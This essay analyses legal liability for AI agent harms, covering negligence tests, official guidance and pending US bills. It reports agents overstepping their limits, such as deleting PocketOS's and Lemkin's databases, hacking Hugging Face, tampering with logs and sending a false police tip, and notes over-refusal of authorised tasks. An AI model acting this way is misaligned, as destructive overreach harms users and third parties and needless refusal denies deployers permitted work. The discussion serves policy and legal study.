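The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge called the *Anna C*. In January 1944 she broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. The man who was supposed to look after her had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if B < P × L. Since most precautions only reduce a risk, it is more exact to compare B with the expected harm the precaution prevents.

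The court reduced the barge owner's compensation because the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. The formula therefore also applies to victims who failed to protect themselves, such as PocketOS.

Suppose an airline's agent handles 20,000 cancellations a year and gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong, for example by cancelling two friends' seats when only one of them wanted to drop out. Each error costs a passenger $200. A gate that requires everyone on the booking to confirm would stop 90 per cent of these errors and cost $5,000 a year. These figures are invented.

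The expected harm is 20,000 × 0.005 × $200, or $20,000 a year, and the gate would prevent $18,000 of it. Leaving out the gate looks careless, but the answer changes easily:

| Invented case | Harm prevented per year | Cost per year | Does leaving out the gate look careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $18,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Better model, wrong 0.05 per cent of the time | $1,800 | $5,000 | No |
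| Small airline with 5,000 cancellations | $4,500 | $5,000 | No, but only just |
| Gate also blocks 2 per cent of proper cancellations, at $40 each | $18,000 | $20,920 | No |
| Better model, with a 1 per cent chance each year of a faulty update that wrongly cancels 5,000 bookings | $10,800 | $5,000 | Yes |

With the starting figures, the gate is worth its cost if the agent makes more than about 1.4 errors per 1,000 cancellations. Training that lowers the error rate therefore gives an airline a better excuse for having no gate. But the last row shows that a low average error rate does not excuse the missing gate if one bad update could affect thousands of passengers at once.

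American juries rarely hear the formula. Judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and the lawyers argue about the likelihood of harm, its severity and the cost of preventing it. The likelihood of harm from agents will be hard to establish because measured failure rates vary so much between tests.

The exact chance of a loss matters less when the precaution is cheap and the possible loss is large. Say an agent could cause a $100,000 loss with a powerful token, and an engineer could move the token out of its reach in an hour for $100. Leaving the token there is careless unless the chance of that loss is below one in 1,000, which few businesses could show.

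### Was another design possible?

A product liability claim over a design involves a similar comparison between the product as sold and a safer version. In most American states, the claimant has to identify a specific alternative that was feasible when the company sold the product. She also has to show that it would have prevented or reduced her harm without costing too much or making the product much less useful. She doesn't have to build it, because a qualified expert can explain how it would have worked.

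Experiments with gates can help her expert only if they tested a gate like the one she proposes. The cancellation gate that Reddy and colleagues built was reliable, but their baggage gate was nearly always wrong. An expert who relied on the idea of gates in general would have trouble under cross-examination.

Examples from other companies may persuade a jury more than experiments do. The May version of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes several. Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check it. Its agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60 per cent of the total, without an engineer. An engineer must approve its fixes for another 30 per cent. The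 agent doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include changes to live systems and to permissions. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, sets a limit on the total transfer before each run of its payroll agent, and its hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority. These are the companies' own accounts, so they are better evidence that companies can build such limits than that the limits work well.

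A developer that supplied only the model can reply that it didn't know the airline's rules. But a developer that built the whole agent could have made it block every cancellation until the airline supplied a rule.

Companies often fix a product after an accident, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion, and the fix can suggest that a safer design was possible. American federal courts don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove carelessness or a defect, because companies might then hesitate to make repairs. The claimant can still use it to show that the repair was feasible, if the company disputes that. PocketOS would have better evidence of feasibility, since Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions before the accident. In the Aesthetify case, by contrast, the German judges relied on the company's later filter as proof that it could control its chatbot.

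### Whose precaution was it?

The developer can train the model better and the product builder can ship safe defaults, but only the deployer knows which records are irreplaceable and which payments are unusual. One party's failure doesn't excuse the others, because a court can find several parties careless and divide the loss among them.

A precaution that isn't worth its cost for any single deployer may be worth it for the company that supplies them all. The small airline in the table would spend $5,000 on a gate to prevent $4,500 of harm, so it isn't careless if it goes without one. But suppose 100 such airlines buy their agent from one product builder, which could supply the same gate to all of them for $200,000 a year and prevent $450,000 of harm. By Hand's test, the builder is careless if it leaves the gate out.

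Access is different because PocketOS and Railway could each have taken a precaution that the other could not. PocketOS could have protected its token better, and Railway could have made the token less powerful. It seems right to expect both precautions, even if either alone would have prevented the loss.

### What official guidance now asks for

Governments have begun to publish what they expect of businesses that use agents. The first version of Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, January 2026) advised giving an agent only the tools and data its task needs. It also recommended human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment.

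IMDA went further in the May version, advising businesses to "prefer deterministic rather than non-deterministic limits", such as blocking a tool through access controls instead of telling the agent not to use it. It accepts that a model may be the better safeguard where fixed rules can't easily describe the risk, as with harmful content. Following the framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

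On 1 May, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the agencies tell organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access" and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval, and they list deleting critical records as one that should.

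The agencies also sort their advice by audience. The advice on building in fail-safe defaults is for developers and vendors, and the advice on minimal privileges and human approval is mainly for vendors and operators. A claimant could use this division to argue that a particular company was responsible for a particular precaution.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models had done things nobody had approved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model or the agent framework. DIGIT reports that the centre also wants a human to be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it gets. American technical standards were less advanced. In early 2026 the standards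 institute NIST was still collecting views from banks, hospitals and schools, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties, but they cover only some agents and haven't started to apply. Article 26 requires a business that uses a high-risk AI system to follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee it, monitor how it performs, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through Regulation 2026/1744, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* summarises. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according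 to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but an airline's refund agent or a programming agent probably wouldn't be. So Article 26 would have made no difference for most of the accidents in 2025 and 2026, even without the delay.

### How voluntary guidance can become evidence

In many American states, breaking a safety statute can be enough to prove carelessness if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. Ignoring voluntary guidance isn't enough on its own, but a claimant can offer the guidance as evidence of what a reasonable business knew about the danger and could have done about it. A business that followed the guidance can also offer it in its defence.

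Hackers broke into the computers of the Wyndham hotel group three times in 2008 and 2009, and the FTC accused the company of unfair practices. Wyndham objected that nobody had told it what security the law required. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the case continue, partly because a nonbinding FTC guidebook from 2007 had advised against many of the practices at issue. The judges said the legal test weighs costs and benefits, much like Hand's. The case was about the FTC's powers, not negligence, but someone harmed by an agent with too much access could make a similar argument.

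The date of the accident matters because courts judge a business by what it could have known at the time. When the agent deleted PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026, the first Singapore framework had been out for three months, but the joint guidance didn't come out until a week later. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database before either existed. An American start-up could reasonably say that it didn't follow Singaporean policy papers, but by December 2026 a business would find it much harder to say that nobody had warned it about broad access.

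A defendant has good arguments against treating the joint guidance as a legal standard. The agencies wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, and said it should not be taken as legal advice. It also advises using agents only for low-risk tasks, and a court that applied this literally would find very many businesses careless. Courts are unlikely to go that far. The advice on minimal access is more likely to influence them, because it is specific, often cheap to follow, and much older than AI agents.

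A business can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors had no limits either. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather reports. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still ruled against the owner of the two tugs, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

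### When someone switched off the limit

Suppose a product builder ships an agent that asks for confirmation before every deletion, the deployer turns that confirmation off, and the agent deletes a customer's files. The deployer looks careless unless it added an equally good safeguard. Whether the builder is also liable depends on how it designed the setting that turns confirmation off.

New York's courts have dealt with the same problem in workplace machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. The court ruled that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the design, because the buyer had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), which involved a forklift with a removable overhead guard, the court let a claim go ahead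 because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately designed the forklift to be used without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), about a meat grinder with its guard removed, the court held that a manufacturer may have to warn of the danger of removing a guard even if it isn't liable for the design.

A setting that turns off every permission prompt is more like the removable guard than the hole in the gate, because the developer built it. The developer may also know that many people use it, as Anthropic does. The developer's best defence is that the setting is useful inside a sandbox and comes with a clear warning. A deployer that edited the agent's code to bypass a limit would be in a much weaker position, as the employer in *Robinson* was.

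Some agents have loose limits from the start. IMDA describes OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as permissive by default and advises businesses to tighten its settings before using it. A deployer that skips this step has ignored a published warning, even though it hasn't removed a safeguard.

### Approvals, advertising and surprises

A user's approval of a harmful action doesn't necessarily excuse the company that asked for the approval. Someone else's later mistake usually breaks the chain of responsibility only if it was unforeseeable. Studies have found that people approve most of the dangerous requests they see in a long series, so a mistaken approval may be foreseeable. The company can rely more on the user's approval if the prompt stated the consequences and such prompts were rare. IMDA recommends that businesses track how often their reviewers reject actions and how quickly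 they answer. If a business learns from this that its staff approve everything within seconds and does nothing about it, the data may become evidence against it.

A developer's advertising can shift some of the blame onto it. Under American rules on the sale of goods, which courts have often applied to software, a specific factual claim can become a warranty, while general praise such as "our safest model yet" usually doesn't. If a developer advertised that its agent never acts without permission, but its own tests showed otherwise, a deployer could argue that the developer had misled it.

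The deployer would still have to explain why it relied on the claim. David C warns in the NCSC article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary". A large airline with its own security staff should know this, but a court should expect less of a florist who connects an assistant to her mailbox, since she probably doesn't know it.

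Unforeseeable harm is a defence, but courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and exploded, badly burning an eight-year-old boy. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the workers' employer was liable because burns from the lamps were foreseeable. Similarly, a business can foresee that an agent with the power to delete a database might delete it, even if it doesn't foresee that the agent will find a password in an unrelated file. The defence would be stronger if no test, incident or warning had suggested that kind of harm.

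### What logs prove

A good log includes each tool call with its arguments, the credential it used, the state of the records at that moment, and what any gate or reviewer decided. An expert can then run the logged call through the gate that the claimant says was missing. If the gate is a fixed rule, it gives the same result every time, so the expert can show whether it would have prevented the loss. The expert can be less certain about a guard model, because it may judge the same action differently from one run to the next.

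Logs can also show what a business knew. If an agent tried to delete customer records three times in March and a gate stopped it, the business can't call a successful deletion in June unforeseeable. A company might keep fewer records to avoid creating such evidence, but it would then have no way to show that its gate worked or that a customer had confirmed an action.

IMDA warns that a model's logged reasoning may not faithfully explain the agent's actions. The record of calls can mislead too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an attacker uses a purchasing agent's identity to approve payments, so the logs look legitimate. In another, an agent with broad permissions deletes the firewall's logs because someone asked it to. The agencies therefore advise preventing agents from writing to logs and having a human review any request to delete them.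 They also admit that agents produce so much repetitive data that the relevant part can be hard to find.

A company doesn't automatically lose a case because its logs are missing. Under American federal rules, if a company fails to keep electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, the judge can order steps to repair the damage to the other side's case. But the judge can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. The rule doesn't cover a company that never made the records, though a jury may wonder why it ignored so much advice to make them.

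### Harm that is nobody's fault

Even if everyone takes reasonable care, agents will cause some harm. With the starting figures, an airline that installs the gate will still wrongly cancel ten bookings a year. The small airline, which has no gate because one would cost slightly more than it saves, will wrongly cancel 25. Neither airline is careless by Hand's test. The passengers can claim for breach of contract, but a stranger harmed by an equally careful business would get nothing in negligence.

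One reply is that this is true of most accidents. A careful driver sometimes hits someone, and the law has long accepted that some victims will have no claim. But the small airline can predict how many bookings its agent will wrongly cancel, and it keeps the money it saves by using the agent. It's difficult to see why the people harmed should bear the loss just because preventing it would have cost the airline a little more. Strict liability would make the airline pay even if it had been careful.

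## How should liability be divided, and what would the proposed laws do?

A law that imposes liability for harm even when nobody was careless must also specify who pays. If an airline's AI agent wrongly cancels a ticket, the liable party could be the airline, the builder of the agent or the developer of the model. Legal scholars disagree about who it should be, and American lawmakers and campaigners have drafted bills that would assign liability in quite different ways.

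### The cheapest preventer

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, argued for putting the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent, and otherwise pay for the harm. Two years later, he and Jon Hirschoff proposed a more practical test, under which liability falls on whoever was in the best position to compare the cost of the precaution with the cost of the accident and act on the result. A court applying this test only has to identify that party, whereas a court using the Hand formula has to make the comparison itself.

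For some agent failures, it is easy to decide who should bear the loss. Hugging Face could not have repaired OpenAI's sandboxes, and the airline can write its own cancellation rule far more easily than a developer that has never seen the policy. But PocketOS and Railway could each have taken a simple precaution, and a rule that puts the whole loss on one of them gives the other no reason to act.

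The Future of Life Institute applies the argument to developers, because only they control a model's design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. Its examples are a model that leads a child to suicide and one that helps a terrorist build a bioweapon. In both, the harm depends mostly on what the model will say. When an agent deletes a database, the harm depends at least as much on which credentials the agent could reach, which the developer usually doesn't control.

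### Strict liability for developers

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) gives a second argument for strict liability: "Victims can't prove what they can't see." Under strict liability, a victim would still have to show that the agent caused her loss, but she wouldn't have to prove that the developer had been careless, which could require its internal records.

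Economists have another reason for strict liability. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, notes that negligence law encourages care but may do nothing to limit how much people engage in a risky activity. Suppose an agent saves a business 30 cents per task but causes strangers an average of 40 cents of harm, even with every reasonable precaution. The business has taken reasonable care, so it owes the strangers nothing under negligence law and keeps running the agent, at a net loss to society of 10 cents per task. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the 40 cents, so it would stop or look for a safer method.

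The same calculation can also count against strict liability. If each task gives outsiders 25 cents of benefit that the business can't charge for, the total benefit is 55 cents and the task is worth doing, but a business that had to pay for all the harm would still stop doing it. Herbosch gives the example of a partly self-driving car, whose accidents help the maker improve later cars. He suggests society could pay for some of the harm through compulsory insurance or subsidies. The argument seems stronger for drug research than for refunds, where the airline and its customers get most of the benefit.

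American courts can already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, without a new statute. Gabriel Weil discusses this rule in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. The rule usually requires that the activity carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. An AI agent that handles refunds meets neither condition. Testing a model's ability to hack is less common, but the harm usually isn't physical. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

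Scholars are divided too. The legal scholar Anat Lior says in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that some favour product liability, some ordinary negligence, and others strict liability. She favours strict liability, which she says is "not popular right now".

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, argues that the norms of AI are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs such as negligence. He also fears that different liability rules in each state would hold back innovation and hurt smaller developers, and supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, replied that the moratorium would replace emerging forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum". Frazier's point about new norms is a better objection to negligence than to strict liability. A court needs some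 idea of what careful developers do before it can judge carelessness, but it can order compensation under strict liability without making that judgment.

Strict liability for developers could also make deployers careless. If the developer always pays, the airline has less reason to keep an administrator's password away from its agent. Herbosch would therefore reduce the developer's liability in proportion to the deployer's fault.

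### Liability for whoever granted the access

The online essay *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever deploys an agent should pay for the harm it causes. It compares agents to farm animals, whose owners often have to pay for damage the animals cause, whatever anyone intended. The rule is appealing because it is simple. A victim can usually find out whose agent harmed her, and the deployer decided what the agent could access.

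In many American states, dog owners are strictly liable for a bite only if they knew the dog was dangerous. A similar rule for AI agents would make deployers strictly liable only if they knew the agent was dangerous.

Herbosch reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks strict liability is too inflexible for deployers and would judge them by the information they had, the complexity of the agent and the kind of work it was doing. The better a deployer understands an agent's limits, the more care it owes. This gives developers a reason to publish their models' weaknesses, since a well-informed deployer would bear more of the loss. But he also writes that strict liability is necessary to give both developers and deployers the right incentives, which seems to conflict with his conclusion about deployers.

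Herbosch also separates deployers from people who never chose to use the agent. A business harmed by its own agent can protect itself by relying on the agent less, provided the developer has given the business enough information. A patient whose doctor uses an AI to read scans may not know about it. Leaving her with the loss can't make her more careful, so he would let her claim against both the developer and the doctor.

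Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended, and the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that an AI has no intentions in the sense these rules need. If courts kept looking for them, a business could reduce its liability by replacing an employee with software. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards instead. A court could treat the foreseeable results of an AI's actions as if someone had intended them, or require the people behind it to take reasonable care to reduce the risk. Their main examples are defamation and copyright, but the reasoning applies even more clearly to hacking. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper that makes a compatible argument, that an agent's autonomy shouldn't by itself leave nobody responsible.

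Ayres and Balkin's principle is a good answer to a defendant who says that only the agent did it. But it applies to companies that design, deploy and use AI, so the airline and the developer could both accept it and still disagree about who should pay.

### Sharing the loss by control

A court could instead divide the loss according to what each company controlled. The developer would pay for bad training or poor warnings, the builder for unsafe default settings, and the airline for excessive access. Every company would then have a reason to take its own precautions. But litigation would be expensive, because the companies' experts would argue about whether the model caused 30 or 50 per cent of the loss, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

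The victim should not have to wait for the companies to settle how they share liability. Suppose a court finds the developer 30 per cent responsible for a $100,000 loss and the airline 70 per cent, and the airline is bankrupt. If each owes only its own share, the victim gets $30,000. If they are jointly and severally liable, she can collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which then cannot recover the airline's $70,000 share. This is hard on the developer, but unlike the victim, it could have checked the airline's finances or required it to carry insurance.

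The best of these arrangements therefore seems to be to hold the companies jointly liable to outsiders, then divide the liability between them according to how much control each had. This doesn't settle whether the victim should have to prove carelessness first, and it still requires at least one defendant who can pay.

### Defendants who can't pay

A company can't lose more than it has, so liability has less effect on a poor company than on a rich one. For example, a start-up with $2 million might run an agent that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, but the start-up expects to pay only $2,000. It has no financial reason to spend $10,000 a year on a gate that would remove the risk. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged less to businesses that had the gate.

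The largest developers would have the same problem after a catastrophe. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages to ordinary compensation in smaller cases that reveal a risk of something much worse. Suppose a weakness has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the developer could pay at most $50 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $5 million. If the same weakness causes a $10 million accident about once in ten years, adding $950 million to the award for each accident would make up the difference.

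The arithmetic is correct, but to apply it a court would have to estimate a one-in-10,000 chance from almost no evidence. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the extra award in this example is 95 times the compensation.

### Open-weight models

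A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and correct the model. It loses that control when it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define the model) for anyone to download. Users can then remove the model's trained refusals. This danger was discussed at the Senate hearing on agents in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

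Making the deployer liable works if the deployer is a business that can be found and can pay damages, but it does little about an anonymous user running an agent on a rented computer. The Future of Life Institute would make the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by an open-weight model, or by any model derived from it, for five years after release. A developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from the people who create that risk, so this liability might lead it to stop publishing weights.

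That would have drawbacks too. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents after a closed model's safeguards hindered its work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts the companies' argument and thinks open models are more likely to have the opposite effect. Anthropic sells closed models and many of the signatories benefit from open ones, so both sides have an interest in the outcome.

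### Would liability slow down useful agents?

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that two bills Hawley had recently introduced would set back American AI and the economy.

Whether adoption slows depends partly on who has to pay. Herbosch expects businesses to adopt agents more readily if developers compensate them when the agents fail. The developers would charge more, but a small business might prefer a higher price to a small chance of losing its database. If deployers had to cover all the losses, the same business might wait to adopt agents.

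Liability may also change what agents refuse to do. A customer may sue if an agent deletes a folder, but will rarely sue if it declines to tidy one. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 already failed to complete most tasks that looked risky but were authorised. A strict liability rule that covers only harm would make developers even more cautious. An enforced limit could reduce this pressure, because developers can let an agent attempt more when they know the business using it has capped the possible loss.

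### The administration's position

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that President Trump has added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" but specified no penalty.

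There is a reasonable case for relying on liability. A regulator must decide in advance which precautions to require, while a company that expects to pay for harm can look for the cheapest ones itself. Courts have also adapted old rules to new machines. Herbosch concludes that AI agents need targeted changes to existing law, not an entirely new system. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several lawsuits against AI companies, told Axios that consumer-protection and product-liability law can already cover much of what is needed.

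Existing law leaves gaps in liability for what AI agents do. Hacking law requires intent, negligence law often excludes purely financial losses, and courts haven't settled whether a model is a product. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it's also unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do. If Bessent wants creators to be liable for what they build, he needs Congress to close at least some of these gaps. Congress could do that without dictating how developers train their models.

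Some federal policy proposals would instead limit developers' liability. The Fulcrum describes a framework under which Congress would avoid open-ended liability and would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. An attacker who plants an instruction in an email is arguably such a third party, so a broad version of this rule could protect a developer from claims over prompt injection, even when better training would have prevented the harm.

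### The Senate hearing

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, challenged the administration's position on 30 September 2026 at a hearing of the Homeland Security subcommittee he chaired. He said of agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product", and argued that makers who build them recklessly and cause serious damage should pay (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). At the White House the day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

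Most of the other Republicans present were closer to Trump's position. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, and Ashley Moody asked about incident reporting. Among the Democrats, Andy Kim doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough. Richard Blumenthal urged support for another of Hawley's bills, which he co-sponsors. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI.

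Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, partly supported both sides. He praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, as "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations, and thought that the FTC's powers and state law could already support civil claims. But he warned that the need to prove intent could limit hacking law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already lets victims sue a hacker, though intent is an obstacle to suing a developer. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested amending the Act so that victims could sue developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He would also add strict liability for serious injuries and deaths from such attacks. Strict liability would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which physically injured nobody.

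Other witnesses proposed direct regulation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, wanted developers to give independent evaluators access and to preserve records of their agents' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wanted them to disclose incident logs to outsiders. Such rules would also help liability work, because claimants could use the records as evidence.

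### The AI LEAD Act

None of the bills below appears to have become law by early December 2026. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses.

The AI LEAD Act is the most detailed federal liability bill. Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it with Hawley on 29 September 2025, and the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) lists it under the Judiciary Committee. Durbin retires from the Senate in January, so Hawley or another senator would have to lead the next version.

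The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. A developer would be liable if it carelessly designed the system, gave inadequate warnings or broke a specific promise about it. It would also be strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed. A court could infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and this one was not caused solely by something else.

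In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the sponsors argue that AI companies often prioritize releasing products quickly over safety. They stress that the bill wouldn't require particular precautions. Its supporters include several child-safety groups and the trial lawyers' association, whose members would bring the lawsuits under it.

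The bill's most important change for agents may be its definition of harm, which includes "financial or reputational injury". A victim could therefore claim for lost money alone, which ordinary product liability usually doesn't allow. But the bill is inconsistent about whether businesses can sue. The heading of the section on developers refers to harm to a "business or consumer", and the definition of a claimant includes companies. Yet the section that creates the right to sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. Read literally, that section would give PocketOS and Hugging Face no right to sue in their own names.

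The bill would limit deployers' liability. Suppose an airline licenses a finished agent and gives it an administrator's password, and the agent cancels a stranger's booking. The airline would be liable under the bill only if it had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it, and giving it too powerful a password is probably neither. If the passenger sued both companies, the court would have to dismiss the airline on request, provided the developer was in the case and able to pay. She could still sue the airline under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict. Even so, this part of the bill fits the cheapest-preventer argument badly, because only the airline could have changed the password.

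An airline that wrote its own harness could itself count as a developer, because the bill defines an AI system broadly enough to include the finished agent and a developer as anyone who designs, codes or produces one.

If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would owe whatever the developer would have owed. This helps victims, but an American business using an open-weight model from a small foreign laboratory could end up paying for defects in training it never saw. Foreign developers would have to appoint a representative in the United States to receive lawsuits, though that doesn't guarantee there is any money to collect.

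A model's original developer might still be liable after someone else removes the model's refusals. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer did not authorise it and could not reasonably have anticipated it. People have removed refusals from open models for years, so a court could easily find that the developer should have expected it.

When both companies are at fault, each would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused. That wording is contradictory, because joint and several liability normally isn't limited to each company's portion.

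The bill would also invalidate contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, which could include a developer's usual cap of one year's fees. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after enactment even if the harm happened earlier. Victims of the incidents in 2025 and 2026 might therefore benefit if they sued within four years of discovering the harm and its cause.

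### The hacking bill

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, unveiled the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced", while *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described the bill as introduced.

The proposed law would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and create both criminal and civil liability. As 葉 describes it, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable safeguards. The knowledge requirement would rarely protect a leading developer, since these companies test their models' hacking skills and publish the results. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI could argue that its sandboxes met that standard. Anthropic would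 have a harder time arguing this, because its test environments weren't isolated.

An operator, the person or business running the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. It is unclear how software can be reckless, and Ayres and Balkin want courts to avoid this kind of question. Roll Call's account of Hawley's plan is easier to apply because it applies recklessness to the user's decision to deploy the agent.

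The standard for developers resembles negligence, but violating it would carry criminal penalties, and Murphy has said that executives could go to jail. Prison seems harsh for failing to take reasonable precautions when experts still disagree about which precautions work. A civil claim based on the same standard would be much easier to justify, and it would let a company like Hugging Face sue where current hacking law may not.

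### The CLAIM Act and the model bills

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc reports that reasonable care would be no defence. A developer could therefore no longer escape liability by showing that its training was as good as any other developer's. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

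The Future of Life Institute published two model bills in July 2026 for legislators to adopt or adapt. Both cover only general-purpose models trained with at least about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and capable of causing very serious harm. One bill comes close to dividing liability by degree of control. It would classify these models as products under state law and treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else had substantially and unforeseeably altered the model. Deployers could be jointly liable, with each company's final share based on its contribution to the harm. To decide whether a model was defective, courts would consider its human control mechanisms, its security and how thoroughly the developer had tested it.

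The institute's other bill would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months. Deployers and users would be exempt, and developers couldn't pass the cost on to them by contract. None of the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 described earlier seems to have come close to these thresholds. The argument that victims can't see inside a model applies just as well to someone who has lost $10,000, but she would still have to prove a defect under the institute's proposals.

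### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, took the opposite approach in the RISE Act, introduced in June 2025. A developer would be immune from many civil claims over errors made when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and the specification that guides the model's behaviour, tell professionals about the system's known limits, and keep these documents up to date. The immunity would not cover fraud, recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Lummis is also leaving the Senate in January.

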